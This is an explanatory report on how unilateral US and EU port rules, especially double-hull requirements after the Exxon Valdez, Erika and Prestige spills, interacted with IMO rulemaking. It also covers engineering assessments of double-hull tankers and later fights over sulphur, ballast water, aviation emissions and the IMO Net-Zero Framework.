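The US government objected when a state tried to go further than federal law. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Washington State set up an Office of Marine Safety and told it to write rules giving the "best achievable protection" from oil spills. Intertanko, whose members carried about 60 percent of US oil imports, sued to stop the rules. Thirteen governments sent a diplomatic note in 1996, warning that rules that varied across the United States would cause confusion and set "an unwelcome precedent" for other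 federal countries.

A federal trial court upheld all of Washington's rules, and an appeals court upheld all but one, on navigation and towing equipment. On 6 March 2000 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court in the US Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Locke* (2000). The decision turned on a federal law of 1972, the Ports and Waterways Safety Act, which has two parts:

- *Local waters.* A state may make rules for the peculiarities of a particular port or channel, such as shallow or narrow water, unless the Coast Guard has regulated the subject or decided that nobody should.

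- *The ship and its crew.* Only the federal government may regulate the design, construction, operation, equipment and crewing of tankers. State rules on these subjects fail even if they do not contradict a federal one.

The Court struck down four of Washington's rules, which covered crew training, the crew's command of English, the number of people on watch, and the reporting of accidents anywhere in the world. The first two affected ships far beyond the state's waters, because a crew has to train and learn English before it arrives. The Court sent the remaining rules back to the lower courts. Washington had also relied on clauses in OPA 90 that preserved state powers, but the Court held that they protected only state laws on liability and compensation. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Curbs State Rules on Tankers* reported that the opinion still appeared to allow local rules such as California's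 minimum clearance for ships near an offshore mooring at Huntington Beach.

Lawyers for the federal government told the Court that international shipping depends on reciprocity, with each country accepting the certificates that other flag states issue. Yet the same government had refused since 1992 to be bound by the IMO's hull rules, and it turned away tankers with valid certificates. Its position was a little less inconsistent than it looks, because foreign governments could negotiate with the United States at the IMO, but Washington State had no seat there.

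### Shipowners in the EU court

In 2005 the EU passed a directive requiring penalties for pollution from ships. It covered accidental discharges caused by serious negligence, whereas MARPOL generally excuses accidental damage unless the owner or master acted intentionally or recklessly. Intertanko and other shipping organisations challenged the directive in the High Court in London, arguing that it broke both MARPOL and the law of the sea. The High Court referred the question to the EU's court.

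The European Court of Justice declined to test the directive against MARPOL or the law of the sea convention, according to the court's *The Directive on Ship-Source Pollution Which Provides for Penalties* (2008). The EU is not a party to MARPOL, and copying some of its rules into a directive did not bind the EU to the rest. The EU is a party to the law of the sea convention, but the court held that the convention creates rights and duties between states and gives shipowners no rights they can enforce themselves. The directive stayed in force.

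A shipowner who challenged the EU's hull rules on the same grounds would presumably have got the same answer. Pereira uses the case in *On the Legality of the Ship-Source Pollution 2005/35/EC Directive* to show how hard it is for private parties to enforce environmental treaties against the EU. A flag state could still bring an international claim against EU members, which had all joined MARPOL themselves. But a small flag state has to consider its other dealings with Europe first, and Malta was about to join the EU when its tankers were being sent away.

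### Who bears the cost, and who gets a vote

Lawful port rules can still be unfair to the countries they affect. Japan, India, Russia and Brazil all sent papers to the IMO about the EU's plan in 2003, when members were worried about oil supplies, prices and the effect on other regions. Countries could bargain at the IMO, where Latin American countries and Russia, for example, agreed that the ban would cover heavy crude in return for the exemption for regional voyages. They had no such bargaining power in the European Parliament or in Congress.

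Differences in size between countries make the problem worse. Every port state has the same legal right to set conditions, but Ringbom notes that if a small country does so, ships will go to a neighbour with laxer rules. This is probably why mainly the United States and the EU have used this right.

People on the coast have a similar complaint. Oil from the Prestige reached more than a thousand beaches from France to Portugal, and nobody in Galicia had a vote in the Bahamas, where the owner had registered the ship. Flag states seldom suffer from the spills their ships cause, so they have little reason to pay for prevention. They also have influence at the IMO, where members contribute to the budget according to fleet size. When the Utrecht chapter appeared, the three largest contributors were Panama, Liberia and the Bahamas. A coastal state can sue a negligent flag state under the convention,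 but none had done so by then, partly because of the cost.

The IMO's supporters reply that everyone loses if each region makes its own rules. William O'Neil's protest in October 2003 was partly about this. His successor as Secretary-General, Efthimios Mitropoulos, told the European Parliament in January 2004 that states could adopt higher standards but should apply them only to ships under their own flags. EU standards limited in this way would not have applied to the Erika or the Prestige, since neither flew the flag of an EU country at the time. Mitropoulos did accept that the IMO was slow, and suggested shortening the sixteen months that a MARPOL amendment takes to come into effect.

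The damage to the IMO's authority seems to have been smaller than its members feared. Ringbom found that the EU did not directly challenge IMO rules again in the decade after the Prestige dispute, and that even its large package of safety laws in 2009 caused no major controversy. This was partly because Europe had no major spill in those years, so the calm is weak evidence of what the EU would do after another one. Ringbom also thought that EU plans on greenhouse gases might end the calm.

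The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argues in *What's So Bad about Unilateral Action to Protect the Environment?* (European Journal of International Law, 2000) that unilateral acts range from those that serve purely national policies to those that promote international norms, and that some help to start an international regime. Often the real alternative to acting alone is that nobody acts, so each case needs to be judged separately.

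OPA 90 does well on the second point, because in 1990 the IMO had no double-hull rule, not even in draft. It does less well on the first, because the United States proposed a world rule and then refused to be bound by it. The EU's 2003 regulation does well on the first point but less well on the second. EU members wanted a world rule and accepted the one they got, but the IMO had already scheduled the session that would adopt it. Acting alone gave European ports about 17 months of extra protection from heavy oil in single-hull tankers. Whether that justified overriding the IMO's other members depends on how likely another spill like the Prestige's was in that time.

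## Did acting fast and alone produce good rules?

The main rule, double hulls, was good, but the details were poor. Double hulls greatly reduce the oil that tankers lose in collisions and groundings. But Congress required them before anyone had much experience with large double-hull tankers, and for most of the 1990s neither the United States nor the IMO had suitable technical rules for them. Some owners bought ships that met every requirement and still performed badly. An exemption in the American law also let many of the largest old tankers keep coming to the United States.

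Congress required double hulls before National Academies Press published a long study of alternative tanker designs in 1991. The fullest check on that choice came in the National Research Council's 1998 review. Its committee commissioned Herbert Engineering, a firm whose president sat on the committee, to compare 36 vessels (27 tankers and 9 barges), 19 of which had double hulls.

### How engineers estimate a spill

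Few large double-hull tankers existed before 1990, so the engineers could not simply count their spills. They used a method that the IMO had published in 1995 for judging alternatives to the double hull. It assumes that a ship has already hit something and torn its outer hull, and then works out how much oil would escape. The National Research Council sets out the steps:

1. *The hole.* Classification societies had collected records of 50 to 60 tanker accidents, which give the odds of damage of each size and position. In a grounding, for example, three tears in four are shorter than 30 percent of the ship's length.

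2. *The damage cases.* Engineers apply every possible hole to the plan of a particular ship and note which tanks it opens. This produced 100 to 350 distinct cases per ship for collisions and 300 to 700 for groundings, each with its own probability.

3. *The oil lost in each case.* In a collision, the method counts everything in a breached cargo tank as lost. In a grounding, engineers calculate the loss from the balance of pressure between oil and sea, and a falling tide increases it. Engineers also assume that half of what fills a torn double bottom is trapped oil, which they do not count as spilled.

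4. *The average.* They multiply the oil lost in each case by the chance of that case and add up the results. Collisions then count for 40 percent of the final figure and groundings for 60 percent.

In a hypothetical example, 80 percent of accidents open no cargo tank, 15 percent open one tank holding 10,000 cubic metres, and 5 percent open two such tanks. The average outflow is 0.15 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 2,500 cubic metres. Engineers also report the chance of losing no oil and the average loss in the worst tenth of cases.

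The table gives the results for four of the ships of about 150,000 dwt. For scale, the Exxon Valdez lost about 42,000 cubic metres.

| Ship | Chance of no spill | Average loss (cubic metres) | Average loss in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hull, older design | 14% | 9,126 | 23,652 |
| Single hull, 1978 design rules | 21% | 10,630 | 26,039 |
| Double hull, one tank across the ship | 80% | 4,166 | 29,952 |
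| Double hull, two tanks across | 82% | 2,271 | 17,316 |

Across all sizes, the single-hull tankers spilled oil in 72 to 89 percent of accidents that tore the outer hull, compared with 16 to 22 percent for the double-hull tankers. The National Research Council described double hulls as four to six times less likely to spill, though the ratio was between four and five in its figures for individual ships. Average outflow from the double-hull tankers was between a quarter and a third of that from the single-hull tankers.

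These numbers are good for ranking designs but poor for predicting spills. Most of the recorded accidents involved single-hull ships. A double hull is stiffer and probably tears less, so the method may overstate double-hull losses. It also leaves out how often each kind of ship has an accident.

### The layout that spilled twice as much

The two double-hull tankers in the table differ mainly in how walls, called bulkheads, divide the cargo space. In the first, which the Council called "single-tank-across", each cargo tank runs the full width between the side ballast tanks. In the second, an oil-tight bulkhead down the centre splits the cargo into left and right tanks. Ships with the first layout lost about twice as much oil on average as ships with the second.

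Most of the difference comes from collisions. When another ship cuts through both layers of a hull with undivided tanks, oil from the whole width of the ship can run out through one side. Ships with undivided tanks also have more closely spaced crosswise bulkheads, so one hole is more likely to open two tanks. For the first double-hull ship in the table, the average loss across all collisions was 6,436 cubic metres, and 21 percent of collisions reached the cargo, so the average was roughly 31,000 cubic metres per collision that spilled oil. The ship with the centre bulkhead averaged about 18,000.

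In the worst accidents, double-hull tankers without lengthwise bulkheads did worse than single hulls. This layout was legal everywhere, and more than half of the double-hull tankers below 160,000 dwt had it in at least part of the cargo space. It saved money below about 110,000 dwt because it needed less internal steel, but the saving disappeared nearer 150,000 dwt. Every tanker above 120,000 dwt delivered in the three years before the study had lengthwise bulkheads, partly because buyers had begun to worry about spills and stability.

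The IMO's method also combines the three results into one index, which compares a ship with an IMO reference double hull of similar size:

E = 0.5 × (P ÷ P_ref) + 0.4 × (0.01 + M_ref) ÷ (0.01 + M) + 0.1 × (0.025 + X_ref) ÷ (0.025 + X)

Here P is the chance of no spill, M the average loss and X the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, with both losses given as shares of the cargo. The suffix "ref" marks the reference ship. An index of 1 or more means a design is at least as good as the reference ship. Single-hull tankers scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Of the 15 double-hull tankers, nine scored above 1 and six below, with the lowest at 0.85.

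The IMO created the index to decide whether a novel design protected the sea as well as a double hull. A novel design that scored 0.85 would have failed, but a shipyard could sell a double hull with the same score without having to pass the test. The index also gives more weight to avoiding spills altogether than to limiting the largest ones, so a ship could score 0.87 and still lose more oil in a disaster than the ship it replaced.

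### Tankers that could lean over in port

The second defect concerned stability. A single-hull tanker stays upright however its crew loads it, so the IMO had never set a stability standard for undamaged tankers. A double bottom makes a ship less stable by raising the cargo, and with it the centre of gravity. When the ship tilts, liquid in a half-full tank also runs to the low side and tilts the ship further. This effect grows with the cube of the tank's width, so splitting a tank into two half-width tanks cuts the effect to a quarter (2 × (½)³ = ¼).

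Engineers tested 15 of the 19 double-hull designs for stability, leaving out four barges. Four of the 15 could become unstable while loading or unloading, and all four had undivided tanks in at least part of the cargo space. None of these four tankers would have capsized. Three would have settled at a lean of 8 degrees or less, and the fourth at 15 degrees.

A lean like this is dangerous mainly because the crew can misread it. If they assume that the cargo is lopsided and add weight to the high side, the ship rolls to the other side and leans even further. Several tankers had become unstable at terminals in the United States and abroad. Crews could prevent this instability by following loading rules. On three of the four designs, this meant only keeping enough water in a couple of ballast tanks. On the fourth, crews also had to watch the cargo tanks.

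### Why the rules missed these defects, and how the IMO repaired them

The Council blamed design rules written for single hulls. Congress and the IMO had specified the distance between the two layers of steel, but older rules still governed the tanks inside, and these assumed a ship that was always stable. The Council was "concerned" that the United States had led in requiring double hulls but not in writing the technical guidelines for them. The federal government also paid for little of the relevant research. The Navy spent $25 million on double-hull tanker technology without involving commercial designers or operators.

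Haste partly explains the gaps in the American rule. OPA 90 applied to new orders at once, so yards had to design large double hulls with almost no precedents. Acting alone explains less, because the IMO's members had sixteen months to examine the American proposal and still adopted a rule with the same gaps in 1992. They did foresee that a double-hull ship might not stay afloat after a long tear in its bottom, and they added a requirement to address this. The Council found no real difference between single and double hulls in surviving damage.

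The IMO dealt with stability first. It issued guidance on loading existing ships safely and drafted Regulation 25A, which would require new tankers to be stable by design, whatever the crew did. The Council expected the regulation to be adopted in September 1997 and enforced from February 1999. A rule on outflow would take longer, because the IMO wanted to set a performance standard and let designers choose how to meet it.

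Both fixes seem to have been adopted, since the current American tanker regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, have separate sections on accidental oil outflow and on the stability of undamaged ships.

A performance rule would have caught the undivided tanks from the start and left room for better ships. One design in the study kept undivided tanks for about half its cargo, but its wide side tanks and deep double bottom raised its score to 0.99. Older prescriptive rules assume damage of a fixed length, which tempts designers to put a bulkhead just beyond that length. But performance rules take years to write, and the Council worried about how many inferior ships, each lasting 25 to 30 years, owners would order in the meantime.

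Owners also reported that the space between the hulls needs constant inspection and good paint, and some with double-hull ships 15 to 20 years old had found serious corrosion there. Oil leaking into that space can give off explosive vapour. But double-hull tankers unload faster and their smooth cargo tanks are easier to clean, and most owners thought they could run them safely with extra care.

Even the worst double hull did better in most accidents than the single hulls it replaced. The undivided double hull in the table lost less than half as much oil on average as either single-hull ship. Waiting for perfect technical rules would have led to more orders for single hulls in the early 1990s, and those ships would have stayed in service just as long.

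### The offshore exemption

The exemption for offshore unloading weakened the American timetable more. Until 2015, tankers could escape the age limits by unloading at a deepwater port, or into other vessels more than 60 miles from the coast. Very large tankers often unloaded this way. The exemption had no age limit of its own, though keeping huge old ships far from rocks made some sense.

The only age limit on these ships was the IMO's, which owners could extend from 25 to 30 years by filling the tanks less. The Council assumed that this would reduce the cargo by about 8 percent. With the exemption and a lighter load, a very large single-hull tanker delivered in July 1976 could keep supplying the United States until July 2006, instead of having to leave American waters in January 2000, at age 23.

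In its closing chapter, *Conclusions and Recommendations* (National Academies Press), the committee estimated that many very large tankers from the 1970s building boom would gain about five years in this way. They could stay until 2004–2008 instead of leaving in 1999–2003.

Europe later removed some of that extra time through the IMO's December 2003 amendment, which retired this group of ships in April 2005. In practice, the international timetable retired the oldest of the large tankers in the American trade, because Congress had exempted them from its own timetable. Helton (2014), in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers*, gives 1 January 2015 as the end of single-hull tankers in American waters, the same day the exemption expired.

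It is less clear how dangerous the exempt ships were. The Council feared their quality would decline and asked the Coast Guard to inspect them as strictly as ships entering port. But it also reported that 20 of the 25 tankers above 400,000 dwt, which worked almost entirely in the American trade, had earned the top grade in a demanding voluntary inspection.

### Where the old ships went

The Council expected some of the tankers that section 4115 barred from American waters to go on trading elsewhere. Owners of single-hull tankers between 60,000 and 150,000 dwt were the most exposed, because these ships had to leave the American trade at 23 or 25 years old and were often too small to unload offshore at a profit. The owners could sell them for scrap early or try to trade them elsewhere.

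The Council based this forecast on the rules and the economics of the fleet. It did not track individual ships, and by 1998 only three years of compulsory retirements had passed. It also could not show that the ships calling at American ports had improved, as many people in the industry believed, because the Coast Guard's 1990 inspection records did not include the number or type of ships inspected.

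The Council worried that the largest tankers might move in the other direction, toward the United States. Japan admitted ships over 15 years old only after careful checks, and South Korea had said it would discourage most ships over 20. With the offshore exemption in place, the United States might become the easier destination and end up with some of the oldest single-hull tankers, even though it had been the first to move to ban them. The IMO's amendments of 2001 and 2003 then narrowed the gap between strict and lax ports.

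In the US, the problem was a possible shortage of ships. Owners of the American-built tankers that serve trade between US ports expected to use them for 20 to 35 years or more, so the Act would force them to retire many ships that were still useful. The Council doubted that demand would last long enough to pay for replacements. The Council called for an urgent study of whether the Northeast could still get enough fuel in a severe winter.

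### What happened to spills

Oil spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, and the drop was probably not just luck. Tankers and barges had 18 spills of more than a million gallons between 1973 and 1990, and none from 1991 to 1995. If such spills had continued independently at an average of one a year, the chance of five years without one would be less than 1 percent. If the rate had already halved by 1990, the chance would be about 8 percent.

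But it cannot have come from section 4115. The first compulsory retirements took place in 1995. The Coast Guard issued its rules on operating single-hull tankers in July 1996, and its January 1997 rule on their structure required no changes. The Council thought the more likely causes were owners' fear of liability, stricter inspections by port states and classification societies, and oil companies checking ships before hiring them. It could not separate the effects of these causes, and other parts of OPA 90 had contributed a lot to owners' fear of liability.

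Double hulls also don't prevent spills during transfers, such as loading and unloading. Jin, Kite-Powell and Talley (2004), in *Post OPA-90 vessel oil spill differentials*, found that transfers accounted for 47.5 percent of the oil that vessels spilled into the water in the Coast Guard's 1991–1995 data. The share was probably high because those years had no giant accidents. Over the previous 15 years, collisions and groundings had caused about 70 percent of the spillage from tankers and barges. The Council projected that a complete switch to double hulls would cut the oil lost in those accidents by two thirds, which implies cutting total spillage from these vessels by a little under half.

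Later researchers had more years of data. In *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (2008), Homan and Steiner, who had both worked for the Coast Guard, modelled the number of spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004. They allowed for the amount of oil moved, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the cost of ship repairs. They then tested a marker for the years from 1991 onward, meant to capture the Act's liability rules, and the percentage of tankers with double hulls. Both had a statistically significant link to fewer spills.

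The study is weaker on the cause. The marker picks up anything that changed after 1990, including better inspections. The double-hull percentage describes the world fleet, because the authors could not get a long enough series for ships in American waters. It also leaves out barges, although the study counts their spills. The percentage is zero before 1986 and mostly rises afterward, so it would match any other steady improvement over the same period.

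Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, compared individual accidents instead of yearly totals. They studied pollution incidents involving tankers and tank barges that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, when both single and double hulls were in use. Using tobit regression, a method for quantities that cannot fall below zero, they found that double hulls reduced average spill size by 62 percent in tanker accidents and by 20 percent in barge accidents.

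This is the most direct evidence that the design works at sea. But owners did not assign hulls at random. Double-hull ships were newer, and their owners may have been more careful. If the records leave out accidents in which no oil escaped, the true effect is larger, because preventing those spills is the double hull's main benefit. PWSRCAC's *double hull tanker review*, from a citizens' council in Prince William Sound, notes several such accidents, in which the outer hull broke and the inner one held.

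The tanker result is close to the two-thirds cut the Council projected, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The barge result is far below what the Council expected. Its engineers had found that double hulls helped barges at least as much as tankers, and cut average losses by about 80 percent in most of their comparisons. But they had tested only seagoing barges, and an inland barge may behave differently when it hits a bridge or a riverbank. Barges mattered more than tankers in American waters, because they spilled about half of the oil lost from vessels there between 1991 and 1995, while tankers spilled a tenth.

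## When has pressure from one country or bloc failed to produce a global rule?

Twelve years before the Oil Pollution Act, the United States asked for a global rule requiring double bottoms on new tankers but did not get one. Governments have since acted alone, or threatened to, over sulphur in ship fuel, ballast water, and carbon emissions from aircraft and ships. Only the sulphur campaign has produced a strict global rule, and it took more than twenty years.

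### The tanker conference of 1978

In the winter of 1976–77, several tankers had accidents in or near American waters. The best known, the Argo Merchant, ran aground off Nantucket in December 1976 and lost its entire cargo of more than 7 million gallons of fuel oil. In March 1977, President Jimmy Carter proposed double bottoms for new tankers and segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, for new and existing ones. Without such tanks, a crew fills empty cargo tanks with seawater for the return voyage and later pumps it out along with the oil left on the walls. Carter could apply the same pressure that Congress applied in 1990, because the Coast Guard could set rules for any tanker using American ports.

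The IMO, then under a different name, held a conference in London in February 1978. Twelve days before it opened, a speaker in the House of Lords said that all maritime states supported better and more frequent inspections, so the outcome would depend on the construction and equipment standards, which included double bottoms and segregated ballast (Hansard, 1978).

The delegates rejected double bottoms, but they required new crude carriers of 20,000 dwt and above to place their ballast tanks where they would shield part of the hull. This feature later separated Category 2 tankers from Category 1. Owners of existing crude carriers of 40,000 dwt and above could fit segregated tanks or wash their cargo tanks with crude oil, which leaves less residue. The delegates put off rules for smaller existing tankers. The abstract of the Final Act, *International conference on tanker safety and pollution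 prevention*, lists control procedures for these ships among the subjects of seven resolutions.

Refitting old ships was the expensive part of the American plan. Ballast tanks take up cargo space, so a converted tanker earns less for the rest of its life, while crude oil washing mostly needs pumps and pipes. The United States accepted the compromise. Chemical Week's *Tighter tanker rules to prevent pollution* reports that the Coast Guard began requiring the new equipment, and Congress wrote the conference's standards into law that October. With the Americans satisfied, the threat of separate rules lapsed, and no world rule on double hulls followed until 1992. The Exxon Valdez, delivered in 1986, had a single hull, as the compromise allowed.

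### Sulphur in ship fuel

Most large ships have long burned the thick residue left after refineries make petrol and diesel. It contains a lot of sulphur, which causes acid rain and damages people's lungs. Norway raised the problem at a North Sea conference in 1987, and ten years later the IMO agreed on a world cap of 4.5 percent sulphur. Ship fuel already averaged between 2.8 and 3.5 percent, so the cap changed almost nothing. Oil companies and the countries that produce and refine oil had blocked a lower cap, and a stricter limit of 1.5 percent applied only in special control areas.

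Six European countries asked the IMO to reopen the matter in April 2005. A study published by E-International Relations, which draws on 166 IMO documents, reports that shipowners' associations at first questioned the need for a stricter sulphur cap. By November 2006 Intertanko had broken with them and proposed a cap of 0.5 percent by 2015, because one low cap everywhere would mean tankers no longer had to switch fuels whenever they entered a control area. The oil industry replied that refineries could not reliably make large volumes of residual fuel below 1 percent. Norway had seen no need for a lower global cap, but it changed its mind and backed Intertanko.

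Governments were also ready to act alone. A 2005 EU directive limited the fuel used by ships at berth in European ports to 0.1 percent sulphur from 2010, and some IMO members threatened further rules of their own. The IMO's working papers rated each option partly by how likely it was to provoke unilateral rules. In October 2008 the MEPC adopted the 0.5 percent sulphur cap, to apply from 2020, or from 2025 if a review found too little clean fuel. Owners could keep using high-sulphur fuel if they fitted equipment to clean the exhaust, an option Intertanko had opposed.

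The threats probably helped, but they were not the only pressure. Governments had already cut sulphur from cars and factories, and researchers were estimating how many people ship exhaust killed. Position papers show what delegations argued, which may differ from why they changed their positions. Still, oil companies had fought a strict cap in both rounds, and in the second, some of their customers had switched to supporting one.

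The MEPC has continued to tighten the sulphur rules. In spring 2026 it adopted a control area in the north-east Atlantic with a sulphur limit of 0.10 percent from 2028, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The area covers waters up to 200 miles from the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. In 2002, those countries could not lawfully turn back single-hull tankers in these waters.

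### Ballast water

Ships pump out their ballast water in port, and mussels, crabs and algae have spread this way to coasts where they do great damage. In 2004 the IMO adopted a convention limiting how many living organisms the discharged water may contain. The United States had argued for a tighter limit and did not join. The convention was a new treaty, so it could not enter into force by tacit acceptance. Not enough countries had ratified it until September 2016, and it took effect a year later.

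The US Coast Guard issued its own rule in 2012 for ships discharging ballast water in American waters. Its numerical limits are nearly the same as the IMO's, but the Coast Guard approves treatment equipment itself. It also disagreed with the IMO for years about whether an organism that survives treatment but can no longer reproduce should count as dead.

An owner can satisfy both authorities by buying a system that both have approved. This is inconvenient but manageable, so neither side has had much reason to give way. The public has not pressed them either. Apart from oil spills, pollution from ships is hard to see, as Jane Lister and two other shipping researchers write on LSE's business blog. The MEPC approved a package of amendments to the convention in 2026, but the two regimes remain separate.

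### Aviation emissions

In 2002 the EU set deadlines for two United Nations agencies to agree on measures to cut emissions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had until that year to act on aircraft, and the IMO had until 2003 to act on ships. If either missed its deadline, the EU would take its own measures. Dobson calls this the "ultimatum strategy", in which the EU threatens unilateral action, and sometimes takes it, to make a world body act and to influence what it adopts.

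ICAO missed the deadline, and in 2008 the EU passed a law extending its emissions trading system to flights into and out of its airports from 2012. Under emissions trading, a government issues a fixed number of tradable allowances, and companies must hand in one for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. US airlines challenged the law, but the EU's court found that it did not breach international law.

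Foreign governments had more effect than the lawsuit. Some threatened economic sanctions, China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government bar American carriers from complying. In 2012 the EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights and kept it only for flights within the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours). It described the suspension as a temporary step to keep the ICAO talks moving.

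In 2016 ICAO agreed on a much weaker scheme than the EU's. Airlines that take part must offset the growth in their emissions by paying for cuts elsewhere. If they emitted 100 million tonnes a year in the base period and 130 million later, the 2016 design would require them to buy credits for only the extra 30 million. The EU's system would require allowances for all 130 million, though the EU gave airlines most of their first allowances free. The EU also fixes the total number of allowances, whereas emissions under the ICAO scheme can keep growing as long as airlines buy enough credits. Taking part is voluntary until the end of 2026 and becomes compulsory in 2027 for the countries with the largest shares of world air traffic.

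In 2019 ICAO's members went further and declared their scheme "the only global market-based measure" for international aviation. The European Parliament and the Commission wanted EU countries to record formal reservations, but none did. Dobson thinks the declaration carries more political than legal weight for the EU, which is not a member of ICAO. The EU got a global scheme, as it had wanted, but it had given up most of its leverage four years before ICAO's members agreed on the scheme's contents.

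### European charges on ships and the Net-Zero Framework

The 2003 deadline for ships also passed, and in 2013 the Commission announced that international action had been insufficient. The EU started with a 2015 law requiring ships above 5,000 gross tons to record the carbon dioxide they emit on voyages to and from European ports. A year later, the IMO adopted its own system for collecting fuel data. The EU declined to replace its system with the IMO's because it also wanted data on the cargo carried, checks by independent verifiers instead of flag states, and public figures showing which ships did badly, whereas the IMO's annual summary does not identify ships.

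The EU then made shipowners pay for their emissions. Ships joined its emissions trading system in 2024, and owners had to cover 40 percent of that year's emissions, 70 percent of 2025's and all of them from 2026. A second law, FuelEU Maritime, sets a limit, which falls over time, on the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in large ships' fuel. It covers all the energy a ship uses between European ports and half of what it uses between Europe and elsewhere, according to Sea and Job, and the trading system divides voyages the same way.

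Other governments followed with their own charges. *The IMO Net Zero Framework and the Challenges of Fragmentation* (Burchill and Eestermans, 2026) lists carbon pricing for ships calling at Djibouti and Gabon, and a UK plan to bring shipping into its emissions trading system in July 2026. Shipowners now faced the patchwork of rules that had worried them in 2000.

In April 2025 the MEPC approved the Net-Zero Framework, with 63 countries voting in favour. It combined a global fuel standard with a price on emissions (IMO, 2025). The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* said the framework could become the first binding carbon price under international law.

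The framework set two limits on the emissions intensity of a ship's fuel, a looser "base target" and a stricter one, and both fell each year from 2028 to 2035. Owners of ships that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units". The units for missing the base target would cost $380 a tonne, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). The money would go into a fund to reward ships using very clean fuels and to help developing countries.

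A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of oil a year causes about 37,500 tonnes of emissions, counting those from producing the fuel. If 4 percent of those emissions exceeded the base target, the owner would pay $380 a tonne on 1,500 tonnes, or $570,000, plus a smaller amount for missing the stricter limit. At early December 2026 prices, the fuel would cost about $8.3 million, so the $570,000 would add about 7 percent. The charge would rise as the limits fell, until the owner changed fuels. By comparison, owners paid for a double hull mostly once, when ordering the ship.

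### The adjourned vote of October 2025

The framework still needed formal adoption, so the IMO called a special session for October. By August, the United States had publicly opposed the plan. In *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, Rubio, Lutnick and two other cabinet members called it a global carbon tax that would benefit China. They put other IMO members "on notice" that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it lost the vote.

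In a second statement on 10 October, the US government threatened any country that voted for the framework (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*). It was considering visa restrictions among other measures (Mcarthur, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2025), and it also threatened tariffs and port taxes (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). The United States was proposing to block the framework by using its ports, access to which it had used to start a global rule in 1990.

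On 17 October, the last day of the session, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for twelve months. The IMO's lawyers advised that a vote on procedure comes before a vote on substance, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, so the members voted on the delay first. They approved it by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Lloyd's List reported that Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for the delay, although China had publicly supported the framework before the session. Greece and Cyprus, two EU countries with large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the bloc and abstained, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

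The supporters might well have lost a vote on adopting the framework too. Adjourning took a simple majority, but adopting an amendment to MARPOL takes two thirds. If the same 106 countries had voted, the framework would have needed 71 votes, and only 49 countries had opposed the delay. Even after adoption, countries with half of the world's tonnage could have blocked the amendment by objecting under tacit acceptance. Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers, was among the opponents of the framework.

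Researchers at University College London saw the switches since April as evidence that the American threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. In a later assessment, India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*, they thought American and Saudi pressure was central but that the causes of the shift were hard to separate.

The framework also had weaknesses. Burchill and Eestermans point out that members had not agreed how to divide the money, and many groups hoped for a share, but they still call politics the main reason for the delay. The following week, countries that had been negative about adopting the framework went back to negotiating the details of how it would work. This supports the view that many governments gave way to pressure without rejecting the idea.

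### A new text in December 2026

The talks resumed at the MEPC's April 2026 session, where nearly 100 delegations spoke and members agreed to consider new amendments alongside the 2025 text. The US State Department presented this as a victory. In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, Pigott (2026) announced that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without a carbon tax.

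A working group met in the last week of November and ended without an agreed text. Most of the countries that spoke still supported the 2025 design, according to UCL's account in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Some delegations raised the more basic objection that compulsory payments do not belong in MARPOL's annex on air pollution. On 30 November the IMO extended the regular MEPC session to cover Friday 4 December, the day it had set aside for the postponed vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) concluded that adoption would have to wait until 2027.

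The session ended on 4 December without a vote. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that members wanted a compromise, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would make it harder to write the guidelines and run the checks that the rules depend on. Members instead agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027 instead of the 2025 text. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported that under the outline the rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030. Since a MARPOL amendment enters into force at least sixteen months after adoption, members would have to adopt the text by the end of August 2028 to meet that schedule.

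The outline is weaker than the 2025 framework in several ways, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) sets out:

- *One limit at first.* A single curve would replace the two limits and split into two at some later date. The outline gives neither the date nor the new targets.

- *Investing in place of paying.* An owner who missed the target could invest in projects that cut shipping emissions, and could earn a return on them. The idea came from a group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how it would work, and expected small island states to benefit last.

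- *A later start.* The framework would originally have entered into force in 2027.

In a statement attached to the draft, Tonga warned that the text only postponed "the major fights" and that the remaining differences might be impossible to settle. The island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already saw the 2025 framework as a compromise. Tuvalu's foreign minister talked of taking the matter elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

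### What became of the ultimatum strategy

Dobson argued in 2020 that European pressure had helped bring about the 2016 agreements at ICAO and the IMO. By 2020, in Dobson's account, the EU had moved from demanding that the two agencies agree on something to using its own laws to push for stricter agreements.

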